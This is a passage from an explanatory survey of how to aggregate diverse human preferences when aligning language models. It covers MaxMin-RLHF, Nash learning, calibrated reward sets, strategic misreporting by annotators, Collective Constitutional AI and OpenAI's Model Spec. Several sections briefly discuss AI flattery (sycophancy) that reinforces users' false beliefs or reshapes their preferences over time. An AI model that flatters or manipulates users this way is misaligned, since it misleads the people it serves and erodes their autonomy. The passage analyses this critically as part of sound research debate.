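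Group sizes do not appear in the objective. Suppose each group values its preferred reply at 1 and the other at 0, and ignore the KL penalty. A policy that gives the secular reply with probability p has an expected value of p for the 60% group and 1 − p for the 40% group, so the worse-off group's expected value is highest when p is 0.5. A split of 95 to 5 would give the same result. If there is also a neutral reply that both groups value at 0.7, the optimal policy always gives that reply.

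In the first experiment, 80% of simulated annotators preferred positive film reviews and 20% preferred short ones. GPT-2 learned to write positive reviews but not short ones when trained with a single reward, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. This was an easy case, because the two preferences hardly conflict.

The second experiment used Tulu2-7B, an open model, and GPT-4 simulated the annotators. Each of the three tests had two groups of annotators with different preferences. The method assigned every annotator to the right group after four rounds. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model to the original, averaged over the three tests.

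| Training | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 56.6% | 57.2% |
| Single reward, equal groups | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| Single reward, first group ten times larger | 55.0% | 45.4% |

The last row shows how badly a single reward can work for a small group. But MaxMin-RLHF learned its rewards from groups of equal size, so the fair comparison is with the middle row. Compared with that row, the second group gains only about 4 points, and each test had just 50 prompts.

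The method's main weakness is that it compares reward levels between groups, which pairwise choices do not reveal. Adding 1 to all of the secular group's rewards would fit the choices equally well, but the religious group would then look worse off under every policy, so the trained policy would give only the religious reply. Someone has to put the groups' rewards on a common scale before comparing them.

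### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, do without reward scores altogether. They train a preference model that reads two answers together and predicts the share of people who prefer the first. The policy then has to hold its own against any rival policy π′:

maximise over π the lowest value, over all π′, of P(π preferred to π′)

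Here P is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers an answer from π to one from π′. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In training, the policy and an opponent each generate an answer, and the reward is the predicted chance that people prefer the policy's answer. In the main algorithm, the opponent is a blend of the current policy and the starting model.

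Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, prove that this objective leads to maximal lotteries, a voting rule from the 1960s. A maximal lottery picks an answer at random, with probabilities chosen so that no other answer, or mixture of answers, would beat it on average. If one answer beats each of the others by majority vote, the lottery always picks it. Otherwise, it can choose among several.

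Mixing matters when majorities form a cycle. Suppose 40% of annotators rank the replies secular, neutral, religious; 35% rank them neutral, religious, secular; and 25% rank them religious, secular, neutral. Then:

- Secular beats neutral by 65 to 35, a margin of 30 points.
- Neutral beats religious by 75 to 25, a margin of 50 points.
- Religious beats secular by 60 to 40, a margin of 20 points.

The majority's preferences form a cycle, even though each annotator's are consistent. In a three-way cycle, the lottery gives each reply a probability proportional to the margin between the other two, so the secular reply gets 50%, the religious reply 30% and the neutral reply 20%. Comparing the lottery with a policy that always gives the secular reply confirms this. That policy gains 30 points in the 20% of cases where the lottery gives the neutral reply and loses 20 points in the 30% where it gives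 the religious one. The gains and losses cancel out, as they do for policies that always give either of the other two replies.

The original 60 to 40 split has no cycle in its preferences, so the lottery always gives the secular reply, as it would at 50.1 to 49.9. A KL penalty makes this result less extreme, but the objective itself gives a minority's preferred reply no probability unless there is a cycle.

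Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested both behaviours by training Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to name a favourite colour from 2,048 simulated comparisons. Two fifths of the simulated population ranked the colours red, green, blue, and three fifths ranked them blue, red, green. The model trained with ordinary RLHF almost always answered red, while the one trained with a Nash-style method almost always answered blue, the majority's favourite. When the researchers removed green from the options, the RLHF model switched to blue. In another test, the preferences of three equal groups formed a cycle, so no colour had more support than the others. The Nash-style model gave each colour about a third of the time, but the RLHF model settled on green. These results confirm the theory in a case with three one-word answers, but they provide little evidence about open-ended replies.

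When strengths of preference are unknown, the method also achieves essentially the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee from one anonymous comparison per person, according to the survey by Halpern and colleagues. With a KL penalty, the guarantee still holds relative to policies that stay equally close to the starting model. However, distortion concerns total benefit, so a method with the best possible guarantee can still give the 40% nothing.

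### Several rewards that match the vote

A developer can also train a set of reward models that disagree as often as people do. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, give each reward model a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The set is calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the models that favour one answer equals the share of people who prefer it. The error is

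average over pairs of (weight in favour − share of people in favour)²

If preferences split 60 to 40 between a secular and a religious reply, one reward model with a weight of 0.6 could score the secular reply higher and another with a weight of 0.4 could score the religious reply higher, which makes the error zero. The best single reward model can only match the 60%, so its error is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. Each reward model is then used to train a separate policy.

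The training requires several votes on each pair, but no record of who cast them. The first reward model learns to match the vote shares, and each later one learns to correct the remaining error. After adding each model, the researchers recalculate all the weights. They prove that the number of models needed to reach an error of ε grows only in proportion to 1/ε.

One study trained up to eight reward models, based on Llama 3 8B, on each of four datasets. Three had human votes, and the fourth had votes simulated from model scores. On new prompts, sets of two to four models often had a lower error than any single reward could achieve, and the improvement tapered off at around six. The benchmark favours sets of models because it counts only which answer a reward ranks higher, so an ordinary Bradley-Terry model gets no credit for predicting a 60 to 40 split. The ranking is still reasonable to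 test, because it largely determines what a strongly optimised policy does.

The main weakness is that vote shares do not show which opinions belong together. Suppose half of the annotators want religious condolences and half want risqué wedding toasts. These could be the same people or different ones. A reward model in the set might combine both tastes even if no person has both. The researchers also did not train the final policies. They used each reward model to rank 100 answers to each of 50 prompts and found that the rankings differed.

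### Giving groups influence according to their size

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, want an answer's probability to match the share of people who rank it first. Picking a random person and giving their favourite answer would achieve this exactly, but pairwise data do not reveal everyone's favourite. They do set an upper limit. If only 40% of people prefer the secular reply to the religious one, at most 40% can rank the secular reply first. For each answer y, the method takes the lowest such figure,

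u(y) = the smallest share who prefer y to any one alternative

and makes the policy's probabilities proportional to u. For the 60 to 40 split, this gives 60% and 40%. For the cycle, it recovers the first choices exactly.

| | Secular | Neutral | Religious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who rank it first | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| Highest Borda score, always chosen | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Maximal lottery | 50% | 20% | 30% |
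| Population-proportional | 40% | 35% | 25% |

The method works less well when half of annotators rank the replies secular, neutral, religious and the other half rank them in reverse. Every pair then splits 50–50, so each reply gets a third of the probability, although nobody ranks the neutral one first. No method using only pairwise data could avoid this, because populations with different first choices can produce the same splits.

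Kim and colleagues tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. They measured how often people would prefer the recommended film to a random one. For each film, they also divided the probability of recommending it by the share of people who rank it first, and they reported the lowest of these ratios. A value of 1 means perfect proportionality.

| Method | Preferred to a random film | Lowest ratio |
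|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 78% | 0 |
| Nash learning | 77% | 0 |
| Population-proportional | 60% | 0.49 |

The fall from 78% to 60% is the main weakness. A model that recommends everyone's favourites in proportion will often recommend films that most people don't especially like. Another setting shifts probability towards answers with a high u, which restores popularity but loses proportionality.

The results for language models are mixed. When Qwen2.5-3B answered questions about favourite colours, the lowest ratio was 0.09, compared with almost 0 for direct preference optimization. However, people's preference for the trained model over the original fell from 86% to 62%. On ordinary prompts, the ratio rose from 0.38 to 0.50 for groups that wanted different styles, but only from 0.13 to 0.14 for groups that wanted different levels of expertise. GPT-4.1 supplied these groups' preferences and classified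 the answers.

### Randomising, presenting several views and adapting

A developer who has kept the disagreement must still decide what each user sees. If 60% of annotators prefer a secular reply and 40% a religious one, a model can randomise its replies in the same proportions, without knowing which reply each user wants. If users have the same preferences as the annotators, an average of 52% of them (0.6² + 0.4²) will get the reply they prefer. Always giving the secular reply would satisfy 60%. Randomising therefore reflects the range of preferences in the population but satisfies fewer users. It makes more sense for stories or brainstorming, where users return often and variety is useful in itself.

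A model can present several views in the same reply. This suits a question about whether to hold a religious funeral, since the user probably wants to hear the considerations on each side. It suits a condolence much less well, because a mourner who receives two alternative consolations may feel they are being asked to choose between them. Developers could also use the calibrated set of policies to produce a single consensus answer, but that answer may satisfy neither group.

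An adaptive model chooses a reply to suit each user. In this example, it does better than always giving the secular reply if it guesses the user's preference correctly more than 60% of the time. It could also ask users what they prefer. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues suggest selecting the policy that best fits a preference the user has stated.

### Personalisation and its costs

Personalisation takes adaptation further by learning a separate reward for each user. Few users give enough feedback to train a whole reward model, so one approach in the Halpern and colleagues survey learns a few shared rewards and estimates only how much weight each user gives them:

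r for user i = wᵢ₁ · r₁ + wᵢ₂ · r₂ + …

A few choices can be enough to estimate a person's weights. The case for doing this is strong when the reply one person gets does not affect anyone else. A devout mourner and an atheist do not need to agree on a condolence, so there is no reason to choose one by majority vote. The Meta-led study also found wide differences in preferences within each country, which a separate model for each country would miss.

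One drawback of a personal reward is flattery. A user who approves of agreement will get more of it, even when it encourages a false belief. A shared reward limits this because annotators who dislike being agreed with offset those who enjoy it.

Personalisation can also isolate people. The survey warns that it can narrow the information they see and reinforce what they already think. The training data could make this worse. Once a model has been tuned to give someone secular replies, it stops offering religious ones, so the user can't show that their preference has changed, for example after a death in the family. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues keep their set of reward models small partly to avoid such echo chambers. Occasionally offering a different kind of reply would also help.

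Privacy is harder to protect because the weights are sensitive. A high weight on religious consolation reveals something about a person's faith, even if they have never mentioned it. Keeping the weights on the user's device and letting users see and delete them would each reduce the risk, but a company could still infer a good deal from the replies.

Some requirements should also be the same for everyone. A user may reasonably choose the tone, length and religious content of a reply, but not whether a medicine is dangerous or whether the model helps to deceive a relative. The hard cases fall between these, as when a parent in CoVal wanted help explaining the family's beliefs about being gay. Such cases still need collective decisions even with personalisation, because people also disagree about what individuals should be free to choose.

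### Combining feedback that groups keep to themselves

Federated learning trains a shared model without collecting everyone's data in one place. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment of LLMs* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025), each group scores the model's answers locally and sends only the scores to a central server, which must then combine them into one reward.

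The researchers trained a small Google model, Gemma 2 2B, on 2,554 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's international surveys of public opinion, treating each country as a group. In one task, the model predicted the share of people who would choose each option, and in the other it ranked the options by popularity. A small model for each country predicted that country's answers and scored the shared model against them. The server combined the countries' scores by taking the lowest, the average or the highest, or by using an adaptive rule that gives more influence to countries with poor scores so far.

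Their fairness index measures how similar the countries' scores are:

fairness = average over questions of 1 / (1 + (standard deviation / mean)²)

Two countries with scores of 0.9 and 0.5 give an index of 0.92. Two countries that both score 0.1 give a perfect 1, so the index has to be read alongside the scores. In one set of results the index was 1.00 under all four rules, although the model got the full ranking right less than 30% of the time.

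The paper's abstract says that the adaptive rule consistently achieves superior fairness, but the detailed results include many ties. This is partly by design, because the rule switches to a plain average whenever the index reaches 0.9. Its clearest success was in the ranking task, with a score that gives points for each option in the right position and most points for the top one:

| How the server combined scores | Fairness index | Average score | Worst country's score |
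|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Lowest | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Average | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Highest | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.45 |

Even here, the worst-off country did slightly better under the plain average. The lowest-score rule, which is meant to protect that country, did worst on all three measures. The differences are small and come from one small model, so they are weak evidence for any of the rules. The task also avoids the hardest conflicts, because a model can predict what people in a country think without endorsing it.

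### When people misreport their preferences

People who know how a developer will combine their feedback may gain by misreporting it. This can happen under Borda's rule, and also under methods that protect the worst-off group. In the earlier example, both groups valued the neutral reply at 0.7, so MaxMin-RLHF always gave it. Suppose the religious group instead makes choices that imply it values that reply at only 0.5. The group now appears worse off, so MaxMin-RLHF gives the religious reply 17% of the time and the neutral one 83%. Measured by the groups' true values, the religious group's benefit rises from 0.7 to 0.75, while the secular group's falls from 0.7 to 0.58.

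Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that MaxMin-RLHF and a method that maximises average benefit are both open to manipulation. With the second method, a single dishonest annotator can, in the worst case, make the policy almost worthless by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody, including that annotator, cares about.

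A method is strategy-proof if no annotator can expect a policy they like better from misreporting their preferences, whatever the others do. However, the researchers prove that with k annotators, any strategy-proof method can end up with as little as 1/k of the best achievable benefit. Classic results on voting imply that such a method must in effect follow one person's wishes or choose between two fixed answers. Picking that person at random does not solve the problem. If each of 100 annotators values a different answer at 1 and the other 99 annotators' favourites at 0, a random favourite is worth 0.01 on average, while a compromise that everyone values at 0.99 is worth 99 times as much.

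Their method gets around this by accepting a small incentive to lie. It is a more cautious version of Median-of-MLEs that takes the median of the annotators' estimated values for each feature of an answer and allows for uncertainty in these estimates. The most an annotator can gain by exaggerating shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons each annotator makes.

The method has major limitations. If annotators split 60 to 40 on religious content, the median follows the 60%. The guarantee also assumes that the policy can adjust every feature independently, which fails if, for example, warmer replies are always longer. Finally, part of the bound on lost benefit grows with k/√n, where k is the number of annotators and n is the number of comparisons each one makes, so n has to grow faster than k² for that part to shrink. Taken literally, this means 100 annotators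 would each need to make well over 10,000 comparisons, though the bound may be pessimistic. The median in Community Alignment was 67 comparisons per annotator.

Kim and colleagues limit how much a group can gain by misreporting, rather than trying to remove the incentive to misreport. Under their method, a group with a share w of the population cannot raise its favourite's probability above (1 + w)/2, which is 70% for a group of 40%. In the film experiment, misreporting by one group raised its favourite's probability by an average of 6 percentage points under RLHF and 1 point under Nash learning. The gain was less than 0.1 points under one setting of Kim and colleagues' method.

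Developers could also pay annotators in ways that encourage honesty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes payment rules that work even when nobody can check whether an answer is right. The simplest rule pays annotators when their answers agree. On questions of value, this could reward annotators with minority views for guessing what the majority thinks instead of reporting their own opinion. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many real settings. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao, 2026) notes that systems that adjust annotators' influence over time largely assume that people report honestly. None of this work measures how often annotators misreport.

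### Choices that no algorithm settles

Most of these methods need someone to decide what counts as a group. Chakraborty and colleagues looked for two groups because they had simulated two. With real annotators, a developer has to choose the number. If the number is small, a 5% minority with its own mourning customs may be merged into a broader religious group. If the number is large, a handful of people who dislike every reasonable reply could become the worst-off group and control the training.

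Choosing weights raises a similar problem. Srewa and colleagues' average counts every country equally, which would give Italy as much influence as India if applied to the five countries in the Meta-led study. Weighting by population would give India about two thirds of the total, and weighting by the number of chatbot users would give yet another result. A developer might also want to count people who never use the chatbot but are affected by the advice it gives others.

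Someone also has to decide which views to leave out. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues show how to remove reward models that disagree with the population unusually often while keeping the remaining set fairly well calibrated. But a reward model that represents a devout minority may disagree with most people as often as one that represents racists, so the preference data cannot show which to keep.

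## Turning public input into written rules

Preference data cannot show which views to leave out, so some developers settle such questions in a written document and train the model to follow it. A rule might be that the model mentions religion to a mourner only if the mourner mentioned it first. Anyone can read this rule, object to it and notice when it changes, which is hard to do with the weights of a reward model.

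Somebody still has to combine people's judgements. If 60% of people support a rule and 40% oppose it, the drafters must decide whether to include it, how to word it and whether it outranks other rules, such as one about following an operator's instructions. In ordinary RLHF, the loss function determines how differing judgements are combined, whereas with a written document, the people who select, edit and rank the rules decide this.

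### Collective Constitutional AI

Constitutional AI is Anthropic's version of AI feedback guided by a constitution, a written document with principles such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt by Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project to let the public write the principles.

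They recruited 1,002 adults in the United States who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and location, after screening out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's short statements and add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then turned the results into a constitution:

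1. They removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and irrelevant ones, which left 275. One casualty was a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, which the model had no means of doing.
2. They selected the statements with the broadest support.
3. They merged similar statements, so that each idea counted once. Anthropic's own constitution uses the word "harmless" six times.
4. They reworded the statements as instructions for comparing answers.

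For the second step, software sorted participants into two groups according to how they had voted. Each statement then received the score

group-aware consensus = share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree

The cut-off was 0.723, so a statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85% in each. A statement with 99% support in one group and 70% in the other scores 0.69 and fails, even if the first group is large enough that 90% of all participants agree. This protects the smaller group from being outvoted, but the score depends on the number of groups. With four groups, 85% support in each would give a score of 0.52.

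The cut-off also leaves out most of what people disagree about. If both groups split 60 to 40 over mentioning religion to mourners, the more popular position scores 0.36 and its opposite at most 0.16, so the constitution contains neither. The model's behaviour then depends on the constitution's other principles and the rest of its training. Huang and colleagues chose the cut-off to give the public constitution 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. This made the two easier to compare, but it was not based on how participants voted.

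Participants mostly agreed with one another. On a typical statement, the gap between the shares who agreed and disagreed was about 75 percentage points. They agreed partly because the statements were general. People can agree that an AI should be respectful but disagree about how to show respect to someone who is grieving.

### What the comparison found

The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas. The public one put more emphasis on impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same.

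| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0 | 22 |

The last two rows are Elo ratings, which are based on how often people preferred each model's answers. A gap of 22 points means people prefer the higher-rated model's answers in about 53% of comparisons, so they found Anthropic's version slightly more harmless. The public version showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, including age, disability and religion.

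The public version's answers to opinion surveys were 2 to 3 points less representative of Americans across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. This isn't necessarily a failure, because someone can want an AI to be impartial without wanting it to share their views. The public version was more forthcoming on factual controversies. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the other model refused to answer.

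The experiment is good evidence that changing the document can change a model's behaviour without reducing its abilities. It does not show that the public got what it asked for, because the researchers had no direct measure of how well either model followed its constitution, and the people who compared the models were paid raters rather than the participants who had voted.

### OpenAI's survey of 2025

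OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) compared the company's existing Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, with the views of the same 1,000 or so people who supplied the CoVal criteria. Roughly a third of them lived in the United States. Everyone had to read English, though they could explain their choices in their own language.

OpenAI used participants' rankings of four answers to each CoVal prompt, along with their written reasons. Three of the answers reflected different views of how to respond, and GPT-4o wrote the fourth. Participants did not read the Model Spec. A reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, then ranked the same answers by applying it.

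People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. They agreed most on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and least on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% is weaker support for the Model Spec than it seems, because earlier training had exposed GPT-5 Thinking to data on human preferences. When a rule was vague, the model may have relied on what people usually like, and so agreed with participants whatever the rule said.

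OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted new wording and kept the drafts that brought the rankings closer to participants' rankings. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed things that the automated method missed, including that participants would want the model to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent. But the manual approach becomes impractical as the number of participants grows.

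The proposals then went through internal review. Two summaries of the announcement, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), describe the main outcomes:

| Proposal | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| State that political content for a broad audience is allowed, whichever politician or party it concerns | Adopted | Clarified an existing rule |
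| Allow more political content tailored to particular audiences | Not adopted | Could enable political targeting of individuals on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | Matched OpenAI's earlier intentions but needed more research and safeguards |

OpenAI added the adopted changes to the Model Spec that September. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, they included several other improvements based on the survey. Still, the clearest example of an adopted change clarified what the company already allowed, and OpenAI did not adopt two popular requests to allow more. It had said in advance that it was less likely to adopt changes to its highest-ranking rules.

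OpenAI had a reasonable case for refusing tailored political content. Participants judged one answer at a time, and a single tailored message may look harmless even if a million would not. A survey of individual answers cannot capture this kind of risk, so OpenAI's staff, rather than the participants, decided the question. The company acknowledges that it never asked participants whether the final wording matched what they meant. It also concentrated on preferences that most participants shared and left their disagreements for later work.

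### The Model Spec in 2026

OpenAI's *Political campaigning restrictions* still prohibit campaign messages tailored to particular individuals or segments of voters, even if a person reviews each message before it goes out.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains how the company changes the Spec. Any employee can propose a change, dozens have contributed text, and a group from several departments gives final approval. Public feedback is one of several sources of proposals. The company argues that more intelligent models will still need written rules, because intelligence alone does not determine how to trade one value against another, and because people need something specific to debate.

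The Model Spec also ranks its rules. Users and developers cannot override the hard rules, which mostly concern serious harm, but they can override defaults such as tone. This means the drafters don't have to settle every dispute. If the default condolence is secular, a devout user can ask for a religious one, but the default still matters because some mourners will never think to ask.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026) announced a Model Spec reorganised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the update removed much of the detailed guidance on style and added a section on using context to work out what people want. OpenAI said it writes the document and sets the boundaries,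 and developers and users direct the model within them. OpenAI's current models do not yet fully follow the new version, according to *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix).

Broad values leave more to interpretation. "Care" includes attending to people's circumstances and following relevant social norms, but this does not settle whether a model should mention God to a mourner. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a related criticism in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). Mowshowitz considers the new spec similar in practice to the old one, but finds that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases.

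### The argument against preferences as the target

Both projects assumed that a developer should find out what people want and build it into the model. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, reject this assumption. Their argument has four premises:

1. What people reward in the moment often differs from what they say they want. They ask for accuracy but approve of answers that agree with them.
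2. Large numbers of people sincerely hold preferences that harm others. For example, UNICEF figures suggest that about 30% of adults worldwide think that raising a child properly requires physical punishment.
3. A model trained on such preferences would strengthen them by turning them into fluent, authoritative advice for millions of people.
4. Developers cannot stay neutral, because they must either reproduce a harmful majority view or override it.

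They conclude that developers should openly state which objectives override preferences.

The first premise has good support, including the research on sycophancy. The second is true, but some of the evidence for it is weak. Kazeev and Phan cite a survey in which about nine in ten people in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said that getting a job through personal connections was common. That shows how common people think the practice is, not whether they want it. The third premise is plausible, but it rests on research about how institutions and values reinforce each other, not on tests of AI models. The fourth is the strongest, because even supporters of pluralistic alignment usually exclude hateful answers. Together the premises make a good case for limiting the influence of preferences. They do not show that preferences should count for nothing within those limits, and Kazeev and Phan do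 not claim this.

### A floor of fixed objectives

Their proposal is a floor that no preference can override:

maximise competence, subject to accuracy, honesty and lawfulness

Competence means solving the user's actual problem, and developers would measure it by results where they can. The other three are constraints, so a model cannot be less honest to get a better result. For example, it may write a persuasive sales pitch but may not invent a customer's testimonial. If no answer meets all three constraints, the model refuses.

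Making honesty a constraint also rules out lies told for the user's benefit. Suppose a mourner asks whether their father would have lived if they had called an ambulance sooner, and the true answer is "probably". A model trained only to improve the user's wellbeing might learn to say no. Under Kazeev and Phan's proposal, a model could choose what to emphasize and break the news gently, but it could not deny the fact.

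Above the floor, they want models to adapt to people in language, formality and local conventions, and in trade-offs such as individual freedom against obligations to family. The floor does not settle the disagreement over religious condolences, because a condolence can be accurate, honest and legal whether or not it mentions God. Developers would still need a way to combine or separate people's preferences.

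### Who sets the floor

One objection is that nobody elected the people who would define these objectives. Kazeev and Phan reply that a majority can be wrong, and that ordinary RLHF is hardly democratic, since it follows whichever annotators a company paid. They would publish each version of the floor with its reasons and let affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge it. They also say that no new institution is necessary, because benchmarks, audits and safety institutes already govern the floor in practice. Their proposal addresses concerns about secrecy better than concerns about authority, because the right to challenge a published rule gives the public little power if the company or the benchmark's designers can ignore the challenge.

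Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) also reject matching preferences, but they want the people affected to negotiate the standards. Kazeev and Phan fear that negotiation could endorse harmful values if enough participants held them. Kazeev and Phan's alternative avoids that risk only by deciding some questions before anyone negotiates.

A second objection is that the floor reintroduces one culture's values. Kazeev and Phan accept that critics can call it a Western, post-Enlightenment set of values and that any defence of it comes from within a tradition. They answer that each item can be tested by something other than popularity. Accuracy is tested against the facts, competence against results, honesty against what the model represents as true, and lawfulness by whether rules apply predictably to everyone. But someone must choose which results count. They acknowledge that good educational advice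 could mean higher earnings, more autonomy or a more cohesive society, and would leave that choice to the user or treat it as a legitimate disagreement.

More seriously, the floor may fail to exclude the values it was meant to exclude. By Kazeev and Phan's own figures, physical punishment of children at home is lawful in more than 130 jurisdictions. Accuracy would require a model to describe the known harms honestly, but the four objectives don't forbid a parent to accept those harms. Kazeev and Phan also say that values such as gender roles have no external test, and that a disagreement is legitimate when no external test settles it and both sides respect the floor. Read literally, this would allow a model to adapt to many of the sexist views they want to exclude.

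They could add moral principles to the floor, perhaps from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which Barman and colleagues suggested as a boundary. That would exclude more harmful views, but the added principles would lack the external tests that were meant to counter the charge of cultural bias. The floor is therefore more convincing as a defence against flattery and false claims than as a way to settle moral disagreements between cultures.

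### Preferences that change through use

Using AI can change people's preferences, which is another argument against treating them as a fixed target. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) draw on psychology and economics to argue that people have several layers of preferences, from momentary wants to lasting values, and that these change with age, circumstances and the tools people use. Even choosing can change a preference, since people often value an option more after picking it.

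In a formal model by Carroll and colleagues, a person's preferences are part of the situation that the AI's actions affect. For example, suppose a user initially values frank replies at 0.6 and flattering ones at 0.4. Frank replies don't change these values, but months of flattery change them to 0.3 and 0.7.

| What the AI gives | Value by initial preferences | Value by later preferences |
|---|---|---|
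| Frank replies | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Flattering replies | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The user initially prefers frank replies but later prefers flattering ones. Measuring these preferences more accurately would not settle which ones should count. Carroll and colleagues consider a cautious rule under which the AI acts only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing, judged by every possible set of preferences. Kanwal and Tran object that following this rule would often mean doing nothing.

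They would instead let the AI improve a person's estimated wellbeing within limits on how it may change them. One limit concerns regret:

dissatisfaction with what happened, judged by the person's final preferences ≤ ε

The number ε is the most dissatisfaction the developer will tolerate. The flattered user in the example would easily pass this test, because flattery has changed the preferences the test relies on. Kanwal and Tran therefore also want limits on manipulation and on distorting people's beliefs. They present the framework as a sketch and have not tested it, and someone would have to choose each limit.

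Much of their evidence that technology changes people comes from social media. An experiment on 689,003 Facebook users found that changing which posts people saw slightly shifted the emotions they expressed. In another, people who stopped using Facebook before the 2018 US elections became less politically polarised and reported greater wellbeing. These studies show effects on mood and opinions, but they do not show that chatbots change lasting values. The Stanford experiment on flattering AI is more relevant, although it tested only a single conversation.

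The problem is probably small when paid annotators compare answers to strangers' prompts, because the model has little chance to influence them first. It is greater when developers train on regular users' reactions or learn a separate reward for each user. A written rule can help because it does not automatically change with users' approval. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section to the Model Spec that discourages behaviour likely to isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant, according to its release notes. The section has the highest level of authority, so users cannot override it. A mourner who has come to prefer the chatbot to their friends might vote against such a rule, and a survey would not show whether the chatbot had helped to create that preference.
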